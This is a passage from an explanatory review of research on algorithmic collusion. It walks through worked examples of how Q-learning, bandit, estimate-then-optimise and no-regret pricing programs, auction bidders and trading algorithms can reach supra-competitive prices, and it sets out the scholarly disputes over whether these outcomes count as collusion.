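### Matching programs with strangers

The audit's stranger test pairs programs that trained separately, again with learning off. Over 2,000 random matches, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell about as far (to 0.138) when both programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so different price levels can't explain the drop. The programs lacked a shared way of getting back to that price.

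Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn had run a similar test with 20 prices in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022). According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, prices returned to competitive levels on average when the programs were paired with new partners, and Eschenbaum et al. concluded that each program had fitted its training partner too closely. High prices did survive a change of partner when each program could remember only its own last price, which means it couldn't have been responding to a rival's price cut.

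Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the high price as a convention specific to the pair, since neither program can carry it over to a new competitor. But a pair could also have its own convention for punishing price cuts. The stranger test is therefore better evidence about whether collusion would survive a change of competitor than about what keeps prices high within a pair.

### Spontaneous coupling, step by step

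If punishment doesn't hold prices up, something else must keep the programs from learning that a price cut would be profitable. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes one such mechanism, called spontaneous coupling, in which the reward estimates of independent learners move together because each learner's reward depends on what the other does. This happens even when the programs have no memory of past prices.

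Suppose the two sellers can charge only 5 or 3.33.

| | Rival charges 5 | Rival charges 3.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from charging 5 | 25 | 16.7 |
| Profit from charging 3.33 | 27.8 | 22.2 |

Charging 3.33 earns more whatever the rival does, so it is a dominant strategy. Each program keeps one estimate per price and updates only the one for the price it just charged. In this example, the learning rate is 0.1 and future profit has no weight.

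1. Both programs charge 5 and earn 25, so each has an estimate of 25 for that price. Occasionally one of them tries 3.33 at random and earns 27.8. If its estimate for 3.33 was 24.7, it is now 25.01.
2. Since 3.33 now looks better, this program switches to it. Its rival, still charging 5, earns only 16.7. The rival's estimate for 5 drops, and it soon switches as well.
3. Both programs now charge 3.33 and earn 22.2. Their estimates for 3.33 fall quickly, for example from 25.01 to 24.73 after one period. Their estimates for 5 hardly change, because they rarely charge it.
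4. Before long 5 looks better again. The programs go back to it at about the same time, earn 25, and the cycle starts again.

The figures leave out the short spells when only one program has switched. The estimate for 5 is wrong because it comes mostly from periods when both programs charged 5. It should fall once the rival is charging 3.33, but neither program then tries 5 often enough to correct it.

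Banchio and Mantegazza analyse this in a game where two players each have $2 and decide whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Keeping the money is always better for the individual player. When both programs start with the same estimates, though, a continuous-time approximation shows that cooperation can persist if the exploration rate is below

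1 − √((2 − g)/g).

At g = 1.8, keeping the money earns only $0.20 more, and the programs would have to explore about two thirds of the time to be sure of learning this. If they explore less, they can get stuck in a pattern where they cooperate at least half the time. If their starting estimates differ, the behaviour becomes chaotic, but the averages in simulations are similar.

### Learning from prices not charged

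The cycle depends on the estimate for the unused price going out of date. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes obtained competitive prices with programs that avoid this by updating the estimate for every price in each period, based on what that price would have earned against the rival's actual price.

In the two-price example, while both programs charge 3.33, the estimate for 3.33 moves towards 22.2, and the estimate for 5 now moves towards 16.7 at the same speed. The estimate for 5 never becomes the higher one again, so the programs stay at 3.33. Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that a program in their broad class will learn a dominant strategy whenever there is one, whatever algorithms its rivals use, if it updates all its estimates equally fast and the rivals keep exploring. They also show that in the market Asker, Fershtman and Pakes simulated, where the unit cost is 2 and prices can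 go up to 10, two such programs must end up at 2.03 or 2.13, the only two equilibrium prices.

A firm can only do this if it knows enough about demand to calculate what a different price would have earned. Doing so also doesn't prevent every kind of collusion. Calvano and colleagues point out that in the simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, genuine collusion still emerged where it was feasible, even though the programs were instructed to assume rivals would behave competitively.

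### An experiment on keeping the same partner

Spontaneous coupling requires two programs to keep learning from the same series of prices, so regularly changing partners should weaken it. Arslan and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment in September 2026. Each run had four programs in the logit market. In half of the runs each program kept the same partner, and in the other half the researchers re-paired the programs at random about every 50 periods. The researchers also varied whether programs could see their rivals' prices and whether they could send messages, which gave eight conditions with five runs each. Each program had a small language model attached, but a Q-learning table set the prices and the language model had almost no influence on them.

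The researchers registered their main hypotheses and methods of analysis before the experiment, so they couldn't choose a favourable test after seeing the data. Results from analyses they added later are more tentative.

| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval | Pre-registered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same partner v. changing partners: profit gain, averaged over training | +0.27 | 0.20 to 0.35 | Yes (main test) |
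| Same partner v. changing partners: punishment beyond ordinary best replies | +1.5 | −1.5 to 4.8 | Yes |
| Trained programs given a different partner v. their own: profit gain | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 | Yes |
| Same partner v. changing partners: collusion index | +0.17 | 0.12 to 0.22 | No |
| The same, rivals' prices hidden: profit gain at end of training | +0.52 | 0.42 to 0.62 | No |
| The same, rivals' prices visible: profit gain at end of training | +0.15 | −0.13 to 0.46 | No |

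Keeping the same partner raised the profit gain in all 20 pairs of runs. The effect on punishment, measured by summing differences in price steps over 25 periods, is inconclusive. The experiment had only about an even chance of detecting the smallest effect that the researchers considered important. In a further registered test, hiding rivals' past prices from programs that had seen them in training also produced no clear change in punishment.

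In the hidden-price runs, the programs couldn't detect a price cut, so they couldn't punish it. Averaged over training, the profit gain in these runs was 0.53 with a permanent partner and 0.23 with changing partners. For the permanent pairs, a price cut would have raised profit immediately from 80% of the starting points tested. By the 2023 definition, most of these high prices are spurious collusion.

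It is less certain whether coupling caused the high prices. In follow-up simulations with plain Q-learning, the partner effect vanished when there were only two programs, so re-pairing couldn't change anyone's partner. It also vanished when the programs updated their estimates for all prices at once. Both results fit the coupling account. But the researchers had also predicted that updating all the estimates at once would bring prices close to the competitive level, and it did not. Overall, only about half of their predictions about coupling came true. The estimates of permanent partners became more alike than those of other programs, but when prices were hidden, about half of that similarity also appeared between programs that had never met.

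Another possible explanation for the effect is that a program facing several rivals learns to respond to their average behaviour, which is more competitive than that of a single long-term partner. Most of the follow-up results fit this explanation too.

### What remains disputed

The two main accounts, punishment and coupling, explain different findings. Punishment explains why patient programs with memory charge more than impatient ones, and why a single price cut usually loses money. It can't explain high prices among programs that have no memory or can't see their rivals. Coupling can, but only when exploration is limited. It also works just as well when programs ignore the future, so by itself it doesn't explain why patience should raise prices. In the 2023 simulations, memoryless programs that explored extensively at random ended up pricing close to cost, as both accounts would predict.

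Researchers disagree most about patient programs with a memory, like those in the 2020 study. Calvano and colleagues regard their high prices as genuine collusion because the programs came close to optimal behaviour and punished price cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that the programs deter a one-period cut, but argue that prices stay high only because the programs never try anything better. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria, but so slowly that the profits hardly matter to the firm. Learning takes hundreds of thousands of periods, but den Boer and colleagues calculate that, with a discount factor of 0.95, everything a firm earns after the first 165 periods makes up less than 0.1% of its discounted profit.

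If the audit is right, a more capable competitor should be able to exploit trained Q-learning programs. The neural-network methods that Deng and colleagues tested seem to have done this in somewhat different markets.

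## Can prices rise when algorithms ignore their rivals or make no threats?

Prices can rise even when algorithms ignore their rivals or make no threats, at least in theory and in simulations. A program with no data on its rival's prices can end up charging the monopoly price if the two sellers' prices have tended to move together. A seller that sets its prices at random, without reacting to anyone, can also lead a well-designed learning program to charge close to the monopoly price. Neither case involves threats. Researchers disagree about how long such prices would last once firms look for a more profitable way to set them.

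### Estimating demand from one's own prices

*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) argues that many firms use much simpler pricing software than Q-learning. The software fits a demand curve to the firm's own past prices and sales, charges the price that would earn the most on that curve, adds the result to its data and repeats. The curve often leaves out competitors' prices, because the firm can't see them or prefers a simple model.

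In the two-seller market, seller 1's true sales are q1 = 10 − 2p1 + p2, but its program has data only on p1 and q1 and fits a straight line to them. Suppose both prices have the same average, m, and vary equally around it, with correlation r.

1. When seller 1's price is 1 above average, seller 2's price is r above average, on average. So for any given p1, the average p2 is m + r(p1 − m).
2. Putting this into the demand equation gives q1 = 10 + (1 − r)m − (2 − r)p1. The program therefore estimates that raising the price by 1 costs 2 − r sales, when the true loss at a fixed rival price is 2.
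3. On a line A − Bp, the most profitable price is A/(2B). Here that is [10 + (1 − r)m] / [2(2 − r)].
4. Prices stop moving when this equals the current average, m. Solving for m gives 10/(3 − r).

| Correlation r | Estimated slope | Price both charge | Profit of each | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.5 | 2.86 | 20.4 | −0.65 |
| 0 | 2 | 3.33 | 22.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 24 | 0.64 |
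| 1 | 1 | 5 | 25 | 1 |

Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias. The program attributes to its own price some of the sales that resulted from its rival's price rising at the same time. At a correlation of 0.5, its fitted line is 12 − 1.5p. That line predicts that cutting the price from 4 to 3.5 would lower profit from 24 to 23.6, but the cut would actually raise profit to 24.5 if the rival stayed at 4. The error is hard for the program to detect because the line correctly predicts sales of 6 at the price it is charging.

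### Where the correlation could come from

Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, assume the sellers' price experiments are correlated. Each seller tests prices around its current one for a while, fits a line to that batch of data alone, and moves part of the way towards the best price on the line. Suppose both sellers in our market charge a test price half the time. If seller 2 charges its test price in 75% of the periods when seller 1 does, and in 25% of the periods when seller 1 doesn't, the correlation is 0.5 and prices converge to 4. Light and Wang prove convergence for a broad range of demand curves, provided a seller's own price matters enough compared with its rivals' prices. If the experiments are independent, or if every seller includes all its rivals' prices in its estimates, prices converge to the competitive level.

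Rivals might run tests at the same time without planning to. Amazon limits how often outside software can send requests, which encourages repricing programs to work in batches, often at the same times. Many sellers also rent the same repricing software, some of which resets prices at night, and events such as Black Friday change many prices at once. These facts make some correlation between rivals' tests plausible, but we can't infer its size from them.

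Correlated experiments can even push prices below the competitive level. Light and Wang give the example of small sellers that all track one major seller but not each other. Any two sellers' experiments are positively correlated. But once a small seller accounts for the major seller's price, the remaining variation in the other small sellers' price changes is negatively correlated with its own price changes.

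Yang and colleagues (2026) study price imitation, a different link between sellers. According to Baek and colleagues, independent experiments alone lead to competitive prices in that model too, and prices rise only when sellers also copy each other's prices.

Baek and colleagues' own result does not require such a link. Their firms first charge independent random prices, then stop experimenting and rely on their estimates. Suppose both sellers in our market have explored around 2.5. Their past prices are uncorrelated, so each program's first calculated price is the true best reply to 2.5, which is 3.13. Because both programs raise their prices at the same time, each seller's data now contains an early period when both prices were low and a later one when both were higher. The prices are therefore positively correlated. The estimated slopes fall below 2, both programs raise their prices again,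 and the correlation gets stronger. Baek and colleagues prove that once every firm is pricing above its own past average, none of them later drops below it, so the correlation persists. Likewise, once every firm is pricing below its average, none later rises above it.

How high prices go depends on the prices the sellers first explore. If exploration involves very little random variation and the programs then run long enough, two sellers that explored around 2.5 end up at 5. Two that explored around 4 stay at about 4, because a slight dip in both prices is enough to create a correlation of 0.5, at which 4 looks optimal to both sellers. More random variation during exploration brings prices closer to the competitive level.

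The proof requires that all firms explore prices above their best replies to the others' average prices, or that all explore prices below them. With two firms, this condition holds for at least a quarter of the possible pairs of starting average prices. The outcome can still depend on chance. In one set of 2,500 simulations that started just below the competitive price, about a quarter stayed near it and the rest ended close to the monopoly price.

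Baek and colleagues also simulated 801 rental homes in Boston, treating each as a separate firm and using demand estimates from earlier research. They assumed that actual rents were competitive, which put monopoly rents about 25% higher. After 50 periods of exploration and 450 of calculated prices, the median rent was above the competitive level for most starting averages between 20% below that level and 30% above it. In further runs that started 20% below or above it, most rents were above the competitive level after five calculated prices, whereas Q-learning needs hundreds of thousands of periods. The simulation can't show whether Boston landlords price this way or whether their actual rents were competitive.

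### Why the models disagree

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, call a seller oblivious if it leaves its rivals' prices out of its demand estimate, and informed if it includes them. Each seller they study uses all its past data and keeps adding independent random changes to the prices it calculates. If these changes shrink quickly enough, average prices settle at a level that differs from run to run and can lie anywhere in a continuous range.

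Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt found a similar range in 2015 for two oblivious sellers that did not experiment and faced no random changes in demand. Depending on the starting conditions, prices could settle at the competitive or cooperative level, or somewhere else. Baek and colleagues point out that the three researchers constructed a suitable price history for each possible outcome, so they showed which prices can last but not which ones are likely.

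Wu and Zeevi prove that oblivious sellers converge to the competitive price if the random changes stay the same size. The proof requires sellers to experiment a lot relative to how strongly they affect each other, but prices also converged in simulations that missed this requirement by a factor of ten to a hundred.

| Model | Experiments | What correlates the prices | Result if experiments are independent |
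|---|---|---|---|
| Light and Wang | Continue throughout | Tests at the same times | Competitive price |
| Yang and colleagues | Continue throughout | Imitation | Competitive price |
| Baek and colleagues | Only at the start | Both programs adjusting together | Often above competitive |
| Wu and Zeevi, shrinking experiments | Fade out | Both programs adjusting together | A range of prices |
| Wu and Zeevi, constant experiments | Continue at full size | Nothing lasting | Competitive price |

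These results are compatible because the outcome depends on whether most of the price variation in a seller's data comes from its own independent experiments or from the two programs adjusting together. Light and Wang's sellers discard their old data after each batch, so joint movements over longer periods never enter their estimates. In Baek and colleagues' model, the firms keep all their data and stop experimenting, and joint movements soon dominate the data.

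Wu and Zeevi doubt that both sellers would keep pricing too high. In their simulations, two oblivious sellers with the same experimentation schedule mostly settled above the competitive price, but two with very different schedules settled close to it. The seller that experiments much more learns its true demand slope and can choose its best reply, while its rival generally can't. Each seller therefore has a reason to experiment more than the other, until both experiment constantly and the correlation disappears. Constant experimentation is costly, and in our market random price changes with a standard deviation of 0.25 would cost a seller 0.125 per period. An informed seller avoids this cost, so Wu and Zeevi conclude that firms should take their rivals' prices into account, and that high prices among oblivious sellers are "failures to learn" rather than collusion.

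This argument relies largely on regret to judge sellers, and regret is calculated with the rival's prices held fixed. When both sellers charge 4, each has a regret of 0.5 per period but earns 24 instead of the competitive 22.2. A seller that corrected its estimate would gain the 0.5 only until its rival adjusted, and both prices would then drift towards 3.33. A firm that understood this might prefer not to correct its estimate.

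*Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) studies another model of two learning sellers. The sellers had no way to collude, yet prices repeatedly came close to collusive levels. The paper concludes that parallel price increases are not by themselves evidence of collusion.

### Identical bandit algorithms

Bandit algorithms don't estimate a demand curve, but their prices can become correlated too. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) studied two sellers using the upper confidence bound algorithm, which picks the price with the highest estimated profit after adding a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. The algorithm makes no random choices. As Baek and colleagues describe the result, when demand isn't random either, two copies of the algorithm always choose the same price after the first two rounds.

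In effect, this is a correlation of 1. If the two sellers can charge only 5 or 3.33, each program estimates that 5 earns more, because it never charges 3.33 while its rival charges 5. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2024) extends the result to any pair of identical bandit algorithms that make no random choices.

Randomness can break spontaneous coupling. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2024) proves that prices converge to a Nash equilibrium for a class of bandit algorithms, including Exp3, which picks prices at random but favours those that have earned more. However, the coupling can survive a moderate amount of random exploration.

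### A learning algorithm against a rival that never reacts

So far, prices have been high because sellers misjudged their demand. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes a market where neither seller makes that mistake. Two sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to produce. Each round has one unit of demand, which goes entirely to the cheaper seller as long as its price is at most 1. The monopoly price is therefore 1, and the competitive price is close to zero because each seller would want to undercut the other slightly.

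The first seller uses a no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average regret falls to zero whatever its rival does. Suppose the second seller then chooses to draw a random price between 0 and 1 in every round. At a price of p, the first seller makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at 0.5. Its algorithm learns to charge 0.5 and earns 0.25 per round. The second seller makes the sale whenever it draws a price below 0.5, and earns 0.125 per round on average. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, although the second seller ignores everything its rival does.

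The second seller can do better by choosing the probabilities more carefully. With 100 possible prices, the best distribution gives the first seller almost the same expected profit at every price from 0.36 to 0.98, and a little extra probability on 0.99 moves the first seller's algorithm towards 0.98. The second seller usually undercuts that price, but it draws a higher one often enough that the first seller makes more than a third of the sales. Each earns about 0.36 per round, and buyers pay about 0.73 on average.

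Neither seller has much to gain by changing its algorithm. The second seller's prices follow the same distribution in every round, so the first can do no better than the best reply, which its algorithm has already found. For the second seller, the argument requires the first to have no swap regret, a stricter condition under which the first wouldn't have gained by replacing every use of one price with another. Against such an algorithm, even a strategy that reacts to every price earns hardly more than the best fixed distribution. The two algorithms are therefore approximately in Nash equilibrium, even if the sellers choose them at the same time.

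The average price of 0.73 comes from numerical calculations. The proofs guarantee only that the price stays above some small fraction of the monopoly price, however finely the sellers can set their prices, but they cover any strategy that earns the second seller at least as much as random pricing. The model assumes that total sales don't depend on price, that there are many rounds, and that each seller sees the probabilities behind its rival's prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues extend the results to a version of logit demand, but only if customers are sensitive enough to price differences.

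The effect can be small when products are less similar. In our two-seller market, the second seller's best fixed strategy is to charge 3.57 in every period. A no-regret rival would then settle at 3.39, so both prices would be slightly above the competitive price of 3.33.

The result also depends on one seller not using a typical learning algorithm. If both sellers use no-swap-regret algorithms, prices converge to the competitive level. The same happens when both use common no-regret algorithms that favour the price that would have earned the most against the rival's past prices.

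Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest widening the definition of algorithmic collusion to include such cases. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, agrees that the outcome is non-competitive but says it isn't collusion, because collusion requires at least two willing parties. The first seller only learns the best reply to the demand it faces, as any good pricing algorithm should.

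The second seller does have a lot of regret. It earned 0.36 per round, but with its rival at 0.98, it could in hindsight have earned 0.97 by always charging 0.97. A regulator that tested both sellers for regret would therefore catch it, as *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) points out. But the first seller would soon have responded to a constant price of 0.97, so the second seller isn't making a mistake if its goal is long-run profit. Hartline adds that a regulator may find it hard to distinguish a seller that manipulates the market from one that prices badly.

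### Fast and slow sellers

*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that prices can rise in a competitive equilibrium simply because some sellers change their prices more often than others. Suppose seller 1 sets its price once a week, while seller 2's program checks that price every hour and charges the best reply, (10 + p1)/4. If seller 1 raises its price by 1, seller 2 soon raises its own by 0.25, so seller 1 loses 1.75 sales instead of 2. Seller 1's most profitable price is therefore 3.57, and seller 2 charges 3.39 in response.

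These prices are the same as with the fixed-price seller and the no-regret algorithm, because one seller again commits to a price and the other adapts. The slow seller earns 22.3 and the fast one 23.0, both more than the competitive 22.2. Neither would gain by matching the other's speed, because they would then set prices simultaneously and each earn 22.2.

An oblivious seller would also estimate a slope of 1.75 at a correlation of 0.25, but only the slow seller is right, because its rival does follow its price changes. Light and Wang connect the two cases through conjectural variations, an old idea in economics in which each firm chooses its price as if its rivals' prices will move with its own.

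Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy medicines at five large online retailers in the United States. Some could change prices within the day and others only about once a week. The faster retailers charged less for the same products, which fits the model, in which the faster seller charges less. However, the faster retailers might also have lower costs or different customers, so speed may not have caused the price gap.

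### Can learning reach any collusive outcome?

Folk theorems in economics show that patient sellers who remember past play have many possible equilibria, which can include charging the monopoly price. The standard versions prove that such equilibria exist, but not that a learning algorithm would find one.

Cartea, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion and a folk theorem from learning with bounded rationality*, prove a version of the folk theorem for players that learn as they play and remember only a limited number of past periods. It covers repeated potential games, in which a single function tracks what each player gains by changing its own action. Our two-seller market has such a function. Under certain conditions, including that the players make few enough mistakes, they have a non-zero probability of learning strategies whose average payoffs are close to a given suitable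 target, such as the monopoly profit for each seller. These strategies are also approximately an equilibrium after any history of play, so a player would lose little or nothing by carrying out any punishments they include.

Cartea and colleagues conclude that competition authorities are right to worry about algorithmic collusion. But a non-zero probability can be very small, so the theorem alone doesn't show how often sellers' algorithms would learn to collude.

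## Do bidding and trading algorithms also learn to collude?

In simulations, bidding and trading programs can also learn to hold back from competing, but the outcome depends heavily on the market's rules. Q-learning programs bid far too low in one common kind of auction but bid competitively in another. Programs that trade on private information can learn to trade too cautiously, which raises their profits and makes market prices less informative. The evidence on market makers, who quote prices to other traders, is harder to interpret.

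### Two kinds of auction

Many websites sell advertising space in auctions that last a fraction of a second, so software places the bids. The highest bidder wins, and pays its own bid in a first-price auction or the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. If two advertisers bid $0.60 and $0.40, the winner pays $0.60 in a first-price auction and $0.40 in a second-price auction.

In the second-price auction, a bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so no bid does better than its full value. In the first-price auction, it must bid less than its value to make a profit, and the best bid depends on the rival's. But if the advertisers can only bid in steps of 0.05 up to 0.95, theory predicts the same outcome in both formats. Each has a reason to outbid the other until both bid 0.95, and each then earns $0.025 per auction on average. Collusion here means that the advertisers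 keep their bids low, which reduces the seller's revenue.

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated this auction with two Q-learning programs that had no memory of past auctions and were told only whether they had won. They ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each. In the second-price format, both programs settled on bids of 0.95. In the first-price format, the seller's average revenue was only 0.24, although it varied a lot between simulations. Each bidder therefore earned about 0.38 per auction. On a scale where 1 is the profit from both bidding 0.05, this is a profit gain of 0.79, close to the 0.85 that Calvano and colleagues found in pricing.

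The programs may have bid low only because they stopped exploring too early. To check this, Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 100 million auctions in which the programs kept making random bids 0.1% of the time. Bids in the first-price auctions stayed low, although they kept moving between several levels.

### Why the format matters

The programs can't remember past bids, so they can't punish a rival for outbidding them. Even for bidders that could, the theory of repeated games predicts little difference between first-price and second-price auctions. The threat of a rival bidding 0.95 forever would deter a bidder from breaking an agreement to bid 0.05 if the bidder's discount factor is at least 0.49 in the first-price auction or 0.51 in the second-price one.

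Banchio and Skrzypacz instead attribute the low bids to the first-price winner's incentive to win by as little as possible:

1. Both programs bid 0.30. Each wins half the auctions and earns 0.35 on average.
2. One program tries 0.35, wins every auction and earns 0.65. Higher bids would also win but would earn less, so it stays just above its rival.
3. The rival now wins nothing and tries other bids. When it reaches 0.35, the two share the auctions again, but each earns only 0.325.
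4. Bidding 0.30 used to earn more, and the programs' estimates may still reflect this. They tend to drift back to it, especially if both happen to try lower bids at the same time.

This resembles the spontaneous coupling in the pricing example, where the estimate for an unused price goes out of date. Step 2 is different in a second-price auction. A program that outbids a rival's bid of 0.30 pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95, so nothing keeps its bid close to the rival's. The rival may then have to bid much more to win again, which drives bids up.

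Further simulations made other explanations less likely. The gap between the formats remained when the programs could only try bids one step above or below their current one, and when both programs started at 0.40 and explored enough to leave that bid. But an artificial push towards lower bids made second-price bids fall below the competitive level too.

### Telling bidders what it took to win

The low first-price bids largely disappeared when the programs were told the lowest bid that would have won. They could then update their estimates for every bid at once, like the pricing programs whose prices typically fell to the competitive level. In step 4 above, each program could calculate that a bid of 0.30 would have lost to the rival's 0.35 and earned nothing. It would lower its estimate for 0.30 and have no reason to return to that bid.

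In 500 simulations with this change, bids rose almost to the competitive level. Some stopped at 0.90 because bids could rise only in steps of 0.05, and at that point bidders had nothing to gain from bidding more. Google started giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price.

The finding that first-price auctions bring in less revenue may not carry over to other bidding software. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) notes that the evidence comes from specific implementations of identical Q-learning programs. Results in pricing also depended heavily on the algorithm. In addition, Banchio and Skrzypacz gave both bidders the same constant value, whereas real advertisers value each ad space differently.

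### Bidding for thousands of merchants at once

An advertising platform can also bid on behalf of many competing advertisers. Jin, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Real-Time Bidding with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising*, developed such a system for Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site. Merchants set their bids by hand and let the platform raise or lower them by up to 90%. The site ranks each ad by its bid times its predicted probability of a click. For each click, a merchant pays just enough to keep its ad above the next one, a variant of the second-price rule.

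The data covered 294,768 merchants, too many to give each its own learning agent. Jin and colleagues ranked the merchants by revenue and divided them into groups that took part in about the same number of auctions, with one agent per group. Three or four groups worked best. With more groups, the agents often bid so high early on that they used up their budgets and missed cheaper auctions later. During training, each agent's value estimates depended on every agent's bids, so the agents were not independent learners.

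The researchers compared agents rewarded for their own group's sales revenue with agents rewarded for the total revenue of all groups.

| Average revenue (yuan) | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bids set by hand | 231 | 817 | 4,299 | 5,347 |
| Own-revenue reward | 1,590 | 4,763 | 11,845 | 18,199 |
| Shared reward | 1,185 | 698 | 17,617 | 19,501 |

Most of the improvement over manual bids came from learning, and the shared reward added only another 7%. That gain is uncertain because total revenue varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 757 yuan under the own-revenue reward and 1,144 yuan under the shared one. Group 2 also earned less under the shared reward than with manual bids, so a merchant in that group would have good reason to object to the platform cooperating on its behalf.

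This coordination did not reduce what the merchants paid in total, unlike the low bids in Banchio and Skrzypacz's auctions. The merchants spent over 99% of their budgets under either reward, so the shared reward mainly changed who won which ads. The results come from replaying three hours of past auctions with predicted clicks and purchases. The simulation also kept product prices fixed, although real merchants can choose bids and prices together.

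### Traders who hold back

In financial markets, traders can collude by trading less. A trader who knows that an asset is worth more than its price will want to buy, but buying pushes up the price. When several informed traders compete, their orders move the price close to the true value. If they all buy less, they can buy at a lower price.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates Q-learning programs that trade a new asset each period and know its value. Noise traders place random orders. What the paper calls information-insensitive investors buy when the price is below the asset's average value and sell when it is above, without trying to find out the current value. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders from the programs and the noise traders.

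Suppose two informed traders know that the asset is worth 1 more than average, and each unit they order raises the price by k.

| | Order of each trader | Rise in price | Profit of each trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 1/(3k) | 0.67 | 0.111/k |
| Acting as one firm | 1/(4k) | 0.50 | 0.125/k |

By acting as one firm, the traders earn 12.5% more, but the price moves only halfway to the true value instead of two thirds of the way. Dou and colleagues measure how informative prices are by dividing the variance of informed orders by the variance of noise orders. In this example, full collusion would reduce that measure by 44%.

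The simulated programs reached a profit gain of about 0.75 in a market with little noise and many information-insensitive investors. They did so by learning what economists call a price-trigger strategy, trading cautiously after moderate price movements and aggressively after large ones. They couldn't see each other's orders, but they knew the previous asset's price and value, and a large price movement towards the value suggested that someone had traded aggressively.

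The programs could learn this without reasoning about punishment. Early in training, when rivals were placing random orders, aggressive trading looked best. Once all the programs traded aggressively, profits fell, and the programs lowered their estimates of the value of aggressive trading. After moderate price movements, cautious trading eventually looked better. Cautious trading also kept the next price movement moderate, so the programs kept returning to situations in which they all traded cautiously.

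To test for punishment, Dou and colleagues added unexpected noise orders after training. Very small orders had no effect on average, but larger ones made both programs trade aggressively in the next period and less aggressively in the one after. When they trained programs without access to the last price, the profit gain fell to zero, which is stronger evidence of punishment than the reaction to a shock alone. They found no profitable local deviation, but a longer plan might still be profitable, as it was in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's audit of pricing programs.

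### Collusion from biased learning

When noise trading is heavy, the last price is a poor indicator of what the other programs did, so the price-trigger strategy stops working. Profits still stay above the competitive level because the programs learn to undervalue aggressive trading.

If noise traders buy at the same time as a program, the price rises and the program can lose a lot of money. It then lowers its estimate of that order size's value and stops placing such orders, so no later results correct the estimate. If the noise traders sell instead, the program makes a large profit and overestimates the order's value, but it repeats the order and later results correct the mistake. This imbalance affects larger orders more because their profits vary more with noise. In the example above, the competitive order's profit varies a third more than the smaller collusive order's. The programs therefore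 act as if they were risk-averse, although nobody designed them to be.

| Market | What keeps profits high | Effect of more noise | Effect of more patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many information-insensitive investors, little noise | Reacting to prices | Lower profit gain | Higher profit gain |
| Many information-insensitive investors, heavy noise | Biased learning | Higher profit gain | Little effect |
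| Few information-insensitive investors | Biased learning | Same route at low and high noise | Not reported |

With few information-insensitive investors, the market maker focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders it receives. Informed traders must then trade cautiously, even when they compete, to avoid giving away what they know. Prices are therefore too noisy for a trader to tell whether a rival traded aggressively. In both routes, higher profit gains went with less informative prices, larger pricing errors and lower liquidity, meaning that the market maker had to absorb more of each random order.

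Dou and colleagues call both routes collusion, but acknowledge that the second may not meet the stricter definition in the 2020 pricing study. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to using the word when there is no agreement or intent. Other investors lose money to the programs in either case.

The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to converge. Dou and colleagues point out that hedge funds often train trading programs in simulated markets before using them. But firms would normally train their programs separately, and pricing programs that were trained separately lost most of their profit gain when they first competed against each other.

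### Market makers

A market maker earns the spread, the gap between the price it pays for an asset and the higher price at which it sells. Colluding market makers would keep their spreads wide. Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, report no evidence of collusion, but their programs had little opportunity to learn it.

The programs used PPO, the neural-network method from the pricing comparisons, and couldn't see each other's quotes. First, an adversary program learned to make the market difficult by varying volatility and the number of orders. Program A then learned to make a profit in that market. Finally, three other programs trained separately against a fixed copy of A. B1 maximised its own profit, B2 minimised its opponent's, and a hybrid learned how much weight to give each goal.

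| Programs in the market | Profit of each | Share of orders | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 506 | Nearly all | 4.96 |
| B1 alone | 437 | Nearly all | 4.19 |
| A and B1 | 193 and 275 | 37% and 63% | 4.62 |
| Two copies of B1 | 219 and 223 | 50% each | 4.24 |
| A and B2 | 81 and 261 | 16% and 84% | 4.01 |
| B1 and B2 | 105 and 234 | 24% and 76% | 3.65 |
| A and the hybrid | 172 and 285 | 33% and 67% | 4.63 |

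Wang and colleagues also measured how similar the programs' quotes and holdings were, and how often both lost money at once, which may be a sign of market fragility. A and B1 quoted different prices and held different amounts of the asset, so the researchers concluded that they were competing independently. They suggest that collusion was unlikely because the programs could not influence the asset's price. But the programs chose their own spreads, and market makers would collude on spreads.

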